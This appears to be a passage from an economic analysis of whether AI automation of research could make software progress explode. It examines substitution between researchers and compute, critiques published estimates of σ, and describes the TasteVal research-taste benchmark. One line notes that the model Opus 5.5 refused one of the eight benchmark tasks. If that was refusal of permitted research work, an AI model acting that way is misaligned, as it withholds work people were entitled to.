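Davidson's comment left λ at 1, which reduces the condition to φ > 0. At φ = 0, each doubling of A doubles research effort, which exactly offsets ideas getting harder to find. If φ is above zero, growth accelerates.

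Another commenter doubted that experiments would become cheaper as quickly as AI labor does. Davidson agreed that the two might differ and suggested treating them as separate technologies. Let A now stand only for the efficiency of AI labor, with B for the efficiency of experiments:

dA/dt = θ_A · A^φ_A · F(BK, A · K_inf)^λ

dB/dt = θ_B · B^φ_B · F(BK, A · K_inf)^λ

Whitfill worked out when these equations explode. With σ below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the scarcer input, so its growth is limited by the technology that improves more slowly. Davidson restated the result more simply, saying that AI labor explodes if φ_A + λ and φ_B + λ are both above 1, or if φ_A alone is above 1. He considered the second possibility unrealistic because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. With σ above 1, research effort follows the technology that improves faster,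 so AI labor explodes if either sum exceeds 1.

For example, let λ = 0.6, φ_A = 0.6 and φ_B = 0.3. Then λ + φ_A is 1.2 for AI labor, but λ + φ_B is 0.9 for experiments. Growth explodes if labor and compute are substitutes and slows down if they are complements. If φ_B were 0.5, both sums would exceed 1 and growth would explode in either case. Whitfill concluded that σ decides the outcome only when returns are high enough in one technology and too low in the other, and said this had changed his mind.

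His analysis covers only growth that reaches infinity in finite time, but growth can also accelerate forever while remaining finite at every date. For instance, if φ_B + λ = 1 and φ_A = 1, B grows exponentially and the growth rate of A rises with B.

### When experiments gain less than labor

Between no savings on experiments and savings as large as those on AI labor, there is a simple intermediate case:

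B = A^ψ

The exponent ψ lies between 0 and 1. If ψ is 0.5, software that makes AI labor 100 times as efficient makes experiments 10 times as efficient. With σ below 1, effective compute eventually becomes the scarce input, and research effort approaches

F → γ^(1/ρ) · A^ψ · K

Raising this to the power λ and multiplying by A^φ gives p = φ + ψλ. Explosive growth therefore requires

φ + ψλ > 1, or equivalently ψ > 1/r

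This agrees with Whitfill's result for two technologies. Dividing one of Davidson's two equations by the other cancels F, and solving the result shows that B grows as A^ψ, with ψ = (1 − φ_A)/(1 − φ_B), if φ_A and φ_B are both below 1. Substituting this ψ into the condition φ_A + ψλ > 1 gives φ_B + λ > 1. A low ψ therefore describes poor returns to research on reducing the compute that experiments need.

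The table gives the condition for each case.

| | Only AI labor improves (ψ = 0) | Experiments gain less (0 < ψ < 1) | Both gain equally (ψ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | φ + ψλ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | φ + (1 − γ + γψ)λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Among published estimates of r, Tadepalli lists two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill from 2025, with central values of 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for total research effort. These values are not adjusted for a compute bottleneck. To adjust for one, Ho and Whitfill assume that σ is 1, that compute has a weight of about two thirds and that the compute needed per experiment does not fall. This cuts the returns to a third, or 0.42 and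 0.63, both too low for an explosion. The condition ψ > 1/r already accounts for the bottleneck, so the unadjusted values are the right ones to use in it.

ψ must be above 0.79 at r = 1.26 and above 0.53 at r = 1.89. The next table shows what this means for a lab that starts with 100 times today's labor, at γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, and then improves its software tenfold. To keep growth steady, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/r), which is 6.2 for the lower estimate of returns and 3.4 for the higher one.

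| ψ | Increase in research effort | Enough at r = 1.26 (6.2)? | Enough at r = 1.89 (3.4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | no | no |
| 0.5 | 3.6-fold | no | yes, at first |
| 0.8 | 6.7-fold | yes | yes |
| 1 | 10-fold | yes | yes |

At ψ = 0.5 and r = 1.89, ψ is slightly too low to sustain acceleration, but growth still accelerates for a while because extra labor helps a little. By the third tenfold improvement, effort rises only 3.3-fold and growth begins to slow.

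There is little evidence on the value of ψ. One commenter on the forum post argued that the compute needed for experiments should fall in proportion to the compute needed for AI labor if new algorithms help at every scale and most experiments test small changes to a model's design or data. The reply was that experiments mostly consist of training while AI labor consists of inference, so they need not benefit equally, although experiments might shift toward inference as labs use more of them to produce data. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of pretraining, the main phase of training on text, has improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. If experiments gained at the small-scale rate and AI labor at the frontier rate, ψ would be 0.44. That is below both thresholds, but the comparison is crude because neither figure measures how much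 compute a lab needs to run AI researchers.

### What past returns already include

If experiments came to need less compute in the past, that change may already have raised estimates of r, and a forecaster who then adds a positive ψ would count it twice.

Consider a period of steady growth in which compute had weight γ, and write r_m for the return that an economist would measure by counting only people and chips. Research effort also rose because of B, at γψ times the growth rate of A. Attributing that part of the rise to better returns makes r_m higher than the true r:

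1/r_m = 1/r − γψ

Putting the true r into ψ > 1/r gives

ψ > 1/[(1 − γ) · r_m]

At γ = 0.5, this doubles both thresholds, to 1.59 and 1.06. Neither can be met if ψ is at most 1. So if Ho and Whitfill's estimates left out past savings on experiments, even the higher central value would be too low for an explosion with σ below 1.

Paper counts probably fall between the two cases. Researchers who can run more experiments on the same chips can publish more papers, so the counts should reflect some of the savings. But researchers might also use the savings to run better experiments while publishing the same number of papers. Ho and Whitfill's alternative estimate uses the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI instead of paper counts. Their inputs imply a return of about 0.96, which rules out an explosion at any ψ up to 1 even before this correction.

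### How a higher ρ changes the path

As long as σ stays below 1, raising ρ does not change the eventual condition, but it can prolong an acceleration. If r is 1.89, ψ is only 0.3, and a lab again starts with 100 times today's labor, growth slows from the start at ρ = −0.4 or −0.2. At ρ = −0.1, growth accelerates until software has improved 41-fold.

That acceleration would be hard to notice, however. With λ = 1, the growth rate peaks only 8% above its starting value. It matters more to the lab that growth stays close to its starting rate during those 41-fold gains. The starting rate is 7.7 times what it would be with today's labor, so a forecaster interested in the next few years of progress could reasonably care more about ρ than about whether growth eventually explodes.

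A higher ψ, by contrast, raises the growth of effective compute at every later stage, so a sufficiently high ψ can sustain acceleration even if ρ never changes. A change in ρ could do the same only if it raised σ to at least 1 and the returns satisfied the corresponding condition in the table.

### Freezing the frontier

The feedback from needing less compute per experiment disappears if experiments must stay close to the frontier, because a lab that uses its better algorithms in the next frontier model can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. In this case ψ is 0, and with σ below 1 the condition is again φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ is also close to zero in this version of the model, which makes it the least favorable version for an explosion.

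A reply on behalf of Whitfill and Wu pointed out that a lab could get around this by using its better algorithms to train models of the same capability with less and less compute, rather than training a more capable frontier model every time its algorithms improve. Davidson agreed that this would work "at least for a while". After a tenfold improvement, each full-size run would need a tenth of the compute, so a lab that previously had enough compute for one such run could now do ten.

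A lab could also choose a partial freeze. If it lets the frontier model's effective compute grow only as A^(1−ψ), the number of near-frontier experiments grows as A^ψ, so the lab chooses ψ. To satisfy ψ > 1/r at r = 1.89, it could let the frontier model's effective compute grow at most threefold for each tenfold improvement in software. At r = 1.26, the limit would be 1.6-fold.

The drawback of the freeze is that the lab gets more AI researchers but not smarter ones. Davidson described the result as an explosion in how efficiently a lab can run AI. He suggested that the lab could later use its enormous workforce to develop superintelligence, or train its very efficient algorithms with far more compute. A lab with competitors might find it hard to hold back its best model for long.

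A lab with fixed compute might also discover algorithms that don't work well at larger scales. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms suited to GPT-2 may be bad for GPT-4, and suggest that in a fuller model, software would lose some of its value as training runs grow. They can leave this loss out of their own model because it holds training compute fixed. If a lab ended a long freeze, the effective size of its training runs would jump, and some of its discoveries might no longer work.

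### Tadepalli's two conditions

The conditions so far assume that AI can do all of the lab's research labor. In a reply under the forum post, Whitfill considered what happens if it can do only part. If AI can perform a share *a* of the labor tasks, and human and AI labor combine in a Cobb–Douglas function, the condition φ + λ > 1 becomes φ + *a*λ > 1. At r = 1.89, AI would have to be able to do at least 53% of the tasks. But if only people could ever do certain essential tasks, those tasks would always hold back progress.

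In Tadepalli's model, a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of inference compute carry out many complementary research tasks. Better software raises both capability (the share of tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the output from each unit of inference compute on those tasks). An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, while capability gains alone spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

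Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be above 1. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. He estimates it at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (equivalent to a 2.5-fold improvement each year) by that of research staff (equivalent to a 2.4-fold increase). The capability return describes how fast automation raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research. He derives its baseline value of 3.45 mainly from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

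He then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise one. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws, a finding he considers more robust. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true figure would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

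One way these results leave out experiment compute is that a shortage of experiments can't slow progress in the model. Suppose experiments are complements to labor, and B rises with efficiency to the power ψ. An explosion then needs a third condition, that ψ times the efficiency return is above 1. At the baseline return of 1.07, ψ would have to be above about 0.93. If Tadepalli's draws of the efficiency return are roughly log-normal, as his interval suggests, about 36% of them would satisfy the third condition at ψ = 0.8 and about 8% at ψ = 0.5. Some of those draws would still fail the capability condition.

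The other omission affects the baseline. Tadepalli measures past research effort by staff growth, but labs' compute was growing faster than their staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If experiment compute grew at that rate and had a weight of one half, research effort would have grown faster than staff did, and the efficiency return would be 0.90 instead of 1.07. This correction is rough, but the baseline is so close to 1 that a small change can reverse the result.

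Tadepalli also notes that his model leaves out superhuman research taste, which could work in the other direction. In the model, an AI that chose experiments better than any human would count only as a more efficient worker on that task, although it might save a great deal of experiment compute.

### A threshold for each generation of models

Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI raises research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and progress accelerates by itself if that product is above 1.

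They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the returns to research at 1. They also estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

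As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no measurable speedup at that time. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though they think the staff overestimated the gain. They expect the gain per point to be rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

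The comparison depends on the returns to research. At r = 1.89, the threshold would be 8%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But the 9% is a gain in labor productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research output rises by less, since labor is only one input. At γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a fourfold increase in labor raises research effort 1.8-fold, or 3.8% per point, which would be below the threshold at either value of r.

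Their model includes experiment compute, but the calibration holds it fixed and doesn't estimate how strongly it complements AI capability. With the same parameter values, if a lab already had 100 times today's labor, one more point would have to multiply that labor 3.5-fold to raise research effort by 15%. This would be easier if experiments needed less compute. But the calibration has no separate term for such reductions, and because it measures past compute in chips, its return of 1 already includes any that labs made before.

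## Why spending data struggle to tell the two effects apart

Whether software progress can accelerate on fixed hardware depends on both σ and the growth of B, but the two are hard to separate using labs' past budgets. Chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers, and if research methods had stayed the same, labs' response would show how easily one can replace the other. But methods changed over the same years, and budgets reflect only the combined effect of prices and methods.

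### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They assume that a lab chooses the mix of researchers and compute that produces its research most cheaply. Let w be the wage and r the price of a unit of compute. In their baseline version, cost minimization gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

An economist can therefore estimate σ as the slope of a line.

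The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. (Those spans add up to 25 firm-years, but Whitfill and Wu report 27 in their regressions.) Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where available and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. To price compute, Whitfill and Wu use GPU rental rates and guess which chips each company used each year.

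Research compute is the weakest series. Whitfill and Wu estimate it for each company and year by adding up the training compute of the known models and multiplying by one third, the press-reported ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024. The competing ratio for OpenAI is nine to one, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the open OLMo 3 models.

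The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which adds the logarithm of training compute, ln K_tra, to the right side of the equation. The table shows the results of both versions.

| Sample or method | Firm-years | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
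| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the two main estimates are about as far apart as they could be, because σ = 2.58 implies no speedup ceiling, while σ = 0 implies a ceiling of 1, so extra researchers would add nothing.

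The estimates are less precise once errors in the data are taken into account. When Whitfill and Wu also simulated these errors, the standard errors rose to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for the near-frontier estimate. The 95% interval for raw compute then runs from 1.3 to 3.9, and the near-frontier interval reaches up to about 0.7, the value that Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu describe all their alternative estimates as qualitatively similar, although the 0.89 in the raw-compute column is below 1, unlike the main raw-compute estimate.

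### One equation for both versions

Both versions follow from a more general equation, which Whitfill and Wu do not write down. Suppose that a lab minimizes the cost of F(BK, L), whatever B may be. Its cheapest mix makes the marginal rate of substitution, F_K/F_L, equal to r/w. With B inside the CES formula, that condition is

[γ/(1 − γ)] · B^ρ · (L/K)^(1/σ) = r/w

Taking logarithms, multiplying by σ and using the fact that σρ = σ − 1 gives

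ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) · ln B

If B is constant, the last term is constant too, and the equation reduces to the baseline version. If B = x/K_tra and x is constant, the last term becomes (1 − σ) · ln K_tra plus a constant, which gives the near-frontier version. The two estimates of σ differ because they rest on different assumptions about B.

Subtracting ln(w/r) from both sides shows why the assumption matters so much:

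ln(rK/wL) = constant + (σ − 1) · ln(w/(r/B))

The left side compares the lab's spending on compute with its spending on researchers. On the right, r/B is the price of effective compute, or roughly what it costs to run an experiment. In Whitfill and Wu's data, spending shifted toward compute. This could be because labor and compute are substitutes and experiments became cheaper relative to researchers, so labs bought many more of them. It could also be because labor and compute are complements and experiments became more expensive, so labs had to spend more on them because researchers could not do without them. Davidson gave much the same explanation in a comment on the forum version of the paper. The budgets fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires knowing whether B rose or fell.

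Whitfill and Wu lean toward the near-frontier version in the forum post. They reason that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so changes the estimate enormously. They concede in a footnote that this logic is "far from airtight". The test is evidence against a constant B, but it can't show that B fell. Training compute grew in most years, so in a regression it can act as a proxy for anything else that grew, including algorithms that let experiments use less compute. Under the general equation, training compute should have a positive coefficient if σ is below 1 and B fell, or if σ is above 1 and B rose.

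The constant ratio of one third also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, so the regression has no variation in one of its two inputs. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The near-frontier version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but part of that fit comes from using training compute to predict a third of itself.

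### Adding algorithmic progress

In the same forum discussion, the authors accepted Davidson's point that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. They re-estimated σ, assuming that algorithmic efficiency had doubled every eight months and that these gains applied fully to experiments. The new estimate for the raw-compute version was 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The paper's appendix gives the same number in the row for adjusted compute prices, presumably from the same calculation. On its face, allowing for algorithmic progress changes the estimate from strong substitutes to mild complements.

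That conclusion seems to rest on an algebra error. The comment correctly replaces the price r with r/B but leaves ln(K/L) on the left side. A lab that buys effective compute at the price r/B is choosing BK, so the left side should be ln(BK/L). Moving ln B to the right leaves (σ − 1) · ln B, as in the general equation, whereas the comment has σ · ln B. The missing ln B makes the estimate of σ too low.

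The published numbers are enough for a rough correction if B, w/r and K/L all followed steady trends. Let g_B and g_p be the growth rates of B and w/r, measured in logarithms. A regression that ignores B then gives

(estimated σ − 1) = (true σ − 1) · (1 + g_B/g_p)

When B rises, the last factor is above 1. Ignoring B therefore makes σ look further from 1 than it is, but it does not move the estimate to the other side of 1.

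The comment's regression has the same trend in K/L as the baseline one, but it divides by g_p + g_B instead of g_p. The ratio of the two estimates, 2.58/0.89, is therefore 1 + g_B/g_p, or 2.9. The corrected value is

σ = 1 + 1.58/2.9 ≈ 1.5

The estimate of σ = 1.5 is closer to 1 than the original 2.58, as expected, and still implies that labor and compute are substitutes. The difference between 0.89 and 1.5 is large in practice. At γ = 0.5 and with B held fixed from now on, 100 times today's labor would speed up research about 7-fold at σ = 0.89 and 23-fold at σ = 1.5.

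If B doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year, the two regressions together imply that w/r rose about 1.7-fold a year and compute per employee about 4.1-fold. With those two trends fixed, each assumed growth rate for B implies a different σ.

| Change in B each year | Implied σ |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| 1.7-fold rise (half the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress) | 1.8 |
| 2.8-fold rise (all algorithmic progress) | 1.5 |
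| 6.2-fold fall (near-frontier experiments) | 0.3 |

The last row assumes that headcount grew 1.5-fold a year, so that training compute grew 6.2-fold. Its σ is 0.3 instead of Whitfill and Wu's −0.10 because it uses only the trends and makes the coefficients on w/r and training compute sum to 1, as the theory requires. Their regression leaves the second coefficient free. For some slower falls in B, no positive σ fits the trends.

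Errors in the data can act like a trend in B. One reader calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method puts OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. Whitfill replied that the undercount does not bias σ if it is unrelated to w/r. But w/r rose over the decade, so an undercount that also grew would bias the estimate. If the method's figures were accurate in 2014 but 33 times too low by 2024, the baseline estimate of σ should be about 3.2 instead of 2.6.

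Later work, including the paper by Cunningham and colleagues that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, treats the question as open. Tadepalli needed an elasticity between research tasks for his model. He noted that Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, and used 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy.

### An old impossibility result

More accurate budgets would not solve the problem. In 1978 the economists Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez proved that data on an economy's output, inputs and prices cannot by themselves separate σ from the bias of technical change, the extent to which progress augments one input more than the other. Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, quote the 1978 proof's conclusion that the same data could have come from another production function with "an arbitrary elasticity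 or bias at the observed points".

The CES formula makes the result easy to check. Let Q be a factor that multiplies labor, as B multiplies compute, and let S be compute's share of the lab's spending. If the lab minimizes costs, then for any ρ other than zero the following values reproduce the data exactly:

B = (Y/K) · (S/γ)^(1/ρ)

Q = (Y/L) · ((1 − S)/(1 − γ))^(1/ρ)

Suppose that over some period a lab's compute grows tenfold, its staff doubles, its pace of research triples and compute's share of spending rises from 50% to 60%. With γ = 0.5, these figures fit both ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0.5 exactly. The first value implies that B fell to 0.19 while each researcher became 2.6 times as productive, and the second that B fell to 0.43 while researchers' productivity stayed almost unchanged. Another year of data wouldn't show which ρ is right, because either could fit that year too, with new values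 of B and Q.

Economists usually get around the theorem by restricting how B and Q can move, and their estimate of σ then depends on the restriction. *Is the U.S. Aggregate Production Function Cobb-Douglas?* (Antràs, 2004) shows this with data on the US private sector from 1948 to 1998. Over those years capital per worker rose steadily, but the division of income between capital and labor hardly changed. If progress was neutral, only σ = 1 can account for that. Assuming neutral progress, Antràs gets estimates between 0.99 and 1.02 with his preferred data and method. He then adds only a time trend to the regression, which allows the productivity of capital and that of labor to grow at different constant rates, and most of the estimates drop to between 0.6 and 0.9.

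The formula for the bias in Whitfill and Wu's estimate also explains this result. In general, g_B in that formula is the growth of B minus the growth of Q. Antràs finds that labor's productivity grew about 3% a year faster than capital's, which would almost exactly cancel the rise in wages relative to the price of capital. The factor 1 + g_B/g_p is then close to zero, and the regression gives a σ close to 1 whatever the true value is. For AI labs, the error pushes the estimate away from 1 if B rose faster than Q, because the factor is then above 1. If Q rose faster, for example because programming tools improved more than experiments did, the factor would be below 1.

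Estimating σ with a time trend would be harder for AI labs. Antràs had about 50 years of data, and his estimates still varied widely with the method. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 firm-years, in which nearly everything trended upward, so a time trend would leave little variation from which to estimate σ. It would also assume that B changed steadily, but B may well have changed direction as labs moved between small experiments and large ones.

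Even good data and a flexible model may not be enough to separate the two effects. Stewart and Li used Canadian productivity accounts for 1961 to 2012, which a single agency had compiled consistently. Their model lets the growth rate of each input's productivity change over time. It fitted the data about equally well with several combinations of σ and technical change. They concluded that their results showed the problem identified by the 1978 theorem and that the model had not overcome it. Most researchers have avoided the difficulty by assuming that progress is neutral. According to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018), far more studies have estimated σ on that assumption than have tried to measure the bias of progress.

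### Price changes unrelated to technology

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, explain that researchers could get around the theorem by using price changes unrelated to the bias of technical change. If wages rise for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of workers, the resulting change in the input mix reflects σ alone.

Oberfield and Raval look for such changes in US manufacturing by comparing plants in places with different wages. High local wages could reflect local technology, so they isolate wage differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. Their estimates of σ for individual plants fall roughly between 0.3 and 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole, σ is higher, between 0.5 and 0.7, because rising wages also shift customers from plants that use a lot of labor to plants that use a lot of capital. Epoch AI borrowed the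 0.7 at the top of this range, and using 0.5 instead would lower the speedup ceiling from 5 to 2. Oberfield and Raval also show that if firms' available technologies respond to prices, the resulting elasticity lies between their main estimate and 1. Labor-produced gains in B push a lab's apparent σ in the same direction.

Whitfill and Wu tried something similar by using local wages as an instrument, so that their estimate relies only on the part of w/r that moves with pay in the surrounding area. This guards against the possibility that an improvement inside a lab raised both its wages and its use of compute, but it probably does not remove the problem with B. Oberfield and Raval compare many plants at the same moment, whereas Whitfill and Wu compare each of four companies with itself over time. Local wages rose over the decade in which B was changing, so the two may still be correlated.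 With the instrument, the two versions are as far apart as before, at 2.77 and 0.13.

A sudden restriction on chip exports to one country would be a better natural experiment, since it would change the price of compute for some labs and not others. But economists would have to measure the response quickly, because labs short of chips have a strong reason to invent methods that use fewer of them, which would change B too.

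### The argument from unequal growth

A commenter on Davidson's Forethought post argued against a low σ from history alone. The commenter estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, while the number of people working on frontier AI had grown by only three or four. If labor and compute were strong complements, such unequal growth should have made one of them a hard bottleneck and left labs with little use for more of the other, but labs want more of both.

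This argument is strong when B is constant, as the formula shows. Suppose γ = 0.5 today, and that compute has grown by a factor of 10^8 and labor by 10^3 since AlexNet. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labor in the AlexNet period would have sped up research by just 0.01%, compared with 0.5% now. Adding researchers would have made almost no difference, which is hard to believe of a period in which a few people's ideas mattered so much. The same values imply that a cost-minimizing lab would have spent 99% of its budget on compute then and half now. The commenter pointed out that labs do not appear to be spending a shrinking share on compute.

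One person, citing Whitfill and Wu's work, replied that a large change in the ratio of inputs does not prove much by itself. Compute also became much cheaper, so labs would have bought far more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. The change in the ratio has to be compared with the change in price. This is fair, but the commenter's point about budgets already includes that comparison. If w/r rose and compute's share of spending did not fall, σ must be at least 1, provided B was constant or rising.

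Davidson found the argument persuasive against the simple formula and said it moved him further toward values of ρ above −0.2. He thought it was much weaker if the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which he guessed had fallen slightly over the previous decade. He estimated that effective labor had grown perhaps tenfold, after allowing for duplicated work and the lower quality of later hires. If the number of experiments had stayed the same and ρ were −0.4, the effect of 1% more labor would have fallen from 0.72% to 0.5% over the decade. Compute would have become more of a bottleneck, but extra researchers would still have helped, which is roughly what labs report. The historical argument therefore has the same problem as the regressions, because it counts against a low σ only if B did not fall steeply.

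The commenter also offered a thought experiment that does not rely on past values of B. Imagine a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think a tenth as fast, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter expected such a company to progress perhaps a tenth as fast and saw no reason why the benefit of better, faster staff should stop exactly at today's human level. If only speed differs, the formula with ρ = −0.4 and γ = 0.5 implies that the slow company would progress a quarter as fast as today's labs, and that a company with staff ten times as fast would progress only 2.4 times as fast. Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one. It rests on intuition, and a defender of low substitutability can reply that today's labs happen to be near the point where compute starts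 to limit progress.

### Experiments that could separate the effects

All estimates from budgets also assume that labs minimize costs, which may be false. Another commenter on the forum version guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its progress 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold. If so, a cost-minimizing lab should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute. But Whitfill replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. He agreed that labs may face costs the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of hiring quickly, and that bulk discounts on chips may distort the price of compute.

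Randomized experiments would avoid this assumption and the 1978 theorem, because the experimenter would set the inputs and measure research output directly. Whitfill and Wu plan such experiments. One proposed design randomly assigns researchers different compute budgets and compares how much algorithmic progress they make.

An experiment could separate the two effects by varying both compute and labor. If it varied only compute, a small gain could mean either that compute has a low weight or that the team is too small to use the extra chips. Suppose one group of teams gets 16 times the usual compute, another gets 16 times the usual labor, and a third gets both. The table shows the gain each group would see under three possible descriptions of research.

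| | 16 times the compute | 16 times the labor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4, γ = 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 16 |
| ρ = 0, γ = 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| ρ = 0, γ = 0.63 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 16 |

The first and last rows give the same result for extra labor and differ only for extra compute, so varying labor alone could not distinguish them. The last column tests the formula itself. If both inputs rise 16-fold and progress rises by less, the shortfall measures the losses from working in parallel. Smaller changes would be much less informative. With fourfold changes, the predictions in the first two rows would be 1.8 and 2, a difference few experiments could detect. AI agents could make large changes in labor practical, since running a hundred copies of an agent is much easier than hiring a hundred people.

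Measuring B would require some teams to use older methods. If a new method doubles B, a team using it should match a team with the old method and twice the chips, whatever their size. If the method instead raises ρ, it should give no advantage to a team with today's ratio of labor to compute, but it should be equivalent to more and more extra chips as teams get larger.

A trial of a few days would mostly measure σ with B fixed, while one of several months would measure the higher, long-run elasticity. The compute a trial needs is a bigger obstacle than its length. A trial with small models could not show what happens near the frontier, and only a few companies have enough compute to run one there.

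Labs could also help without running any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they spend on experiments in each area of research and how this changes over time. Within a lab, every area faces about the same wages and chip prices, so when two areas are compared, ln(w/r) drops out of the general equation. If σ and Q are also the same in both, what remains is

change in ln(K/L), area 1 minus area 2 = (σ − 1) × (change in ln B, area 1 minus area 2)

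Suppose the compute needed per experiment fell faster in one area of a lab's research, such as cleaning training data, than in another that depends on near-frontier runs. σ would be above 1 if the lab then increased compute per researcher more in the first area, and below 1 if it increased it more in the second. This method needs an independent measure of how much the compute needed per experiment fell in each area, because spending data alone cannot provide one.

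## What direct measurements of compute savings show

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much compute a researcher's judgment can save on small experiments. The benchmark gives a human or AI researcher a fixed problem and scores how well they design experiments and learn from the results. It doesn't test the choice of problem, which is also part of research taste. A researcher who matches an expert's score with half the compute counts as having twice the expert's taste, so the benchmark expresses taste as a multiplier on compute, much like B.

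### How the benchmark works

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning a model and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions don't leak, but they describe one task they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens of text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, ranging from 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin down to 12 million of Zulu. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score is how well it predicts unseen text in all nine languages.

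Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours of clock time. The researcher only describes experiments and reads reports. A second AI agent, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so differences in coding skill do not affect the comparison. Splitting the work this way seems to have little effect on performance, since Opus 4.8 did about as well when it played both roles.

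The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same chip and the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model with a multiplier of 1 therefore matches the best of a few experts, which is harder than matching a typical expert.

The model's and the expert's attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the hours each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the model needs 20 hours to reach the score that the expert reached after 40, its compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours at a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

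This comparison doesn't work when two researchers are very far apart in ability. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, and use models in between to convert all the results into units of the expert baseline. They tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and took geometric means.

### Fast growth in one measure and slow growth in the other

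The best model, Opus 5.5, has a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on seven tasks because it refused one. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores relative to the experts' scores, regardless of how much compute the model used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

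| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

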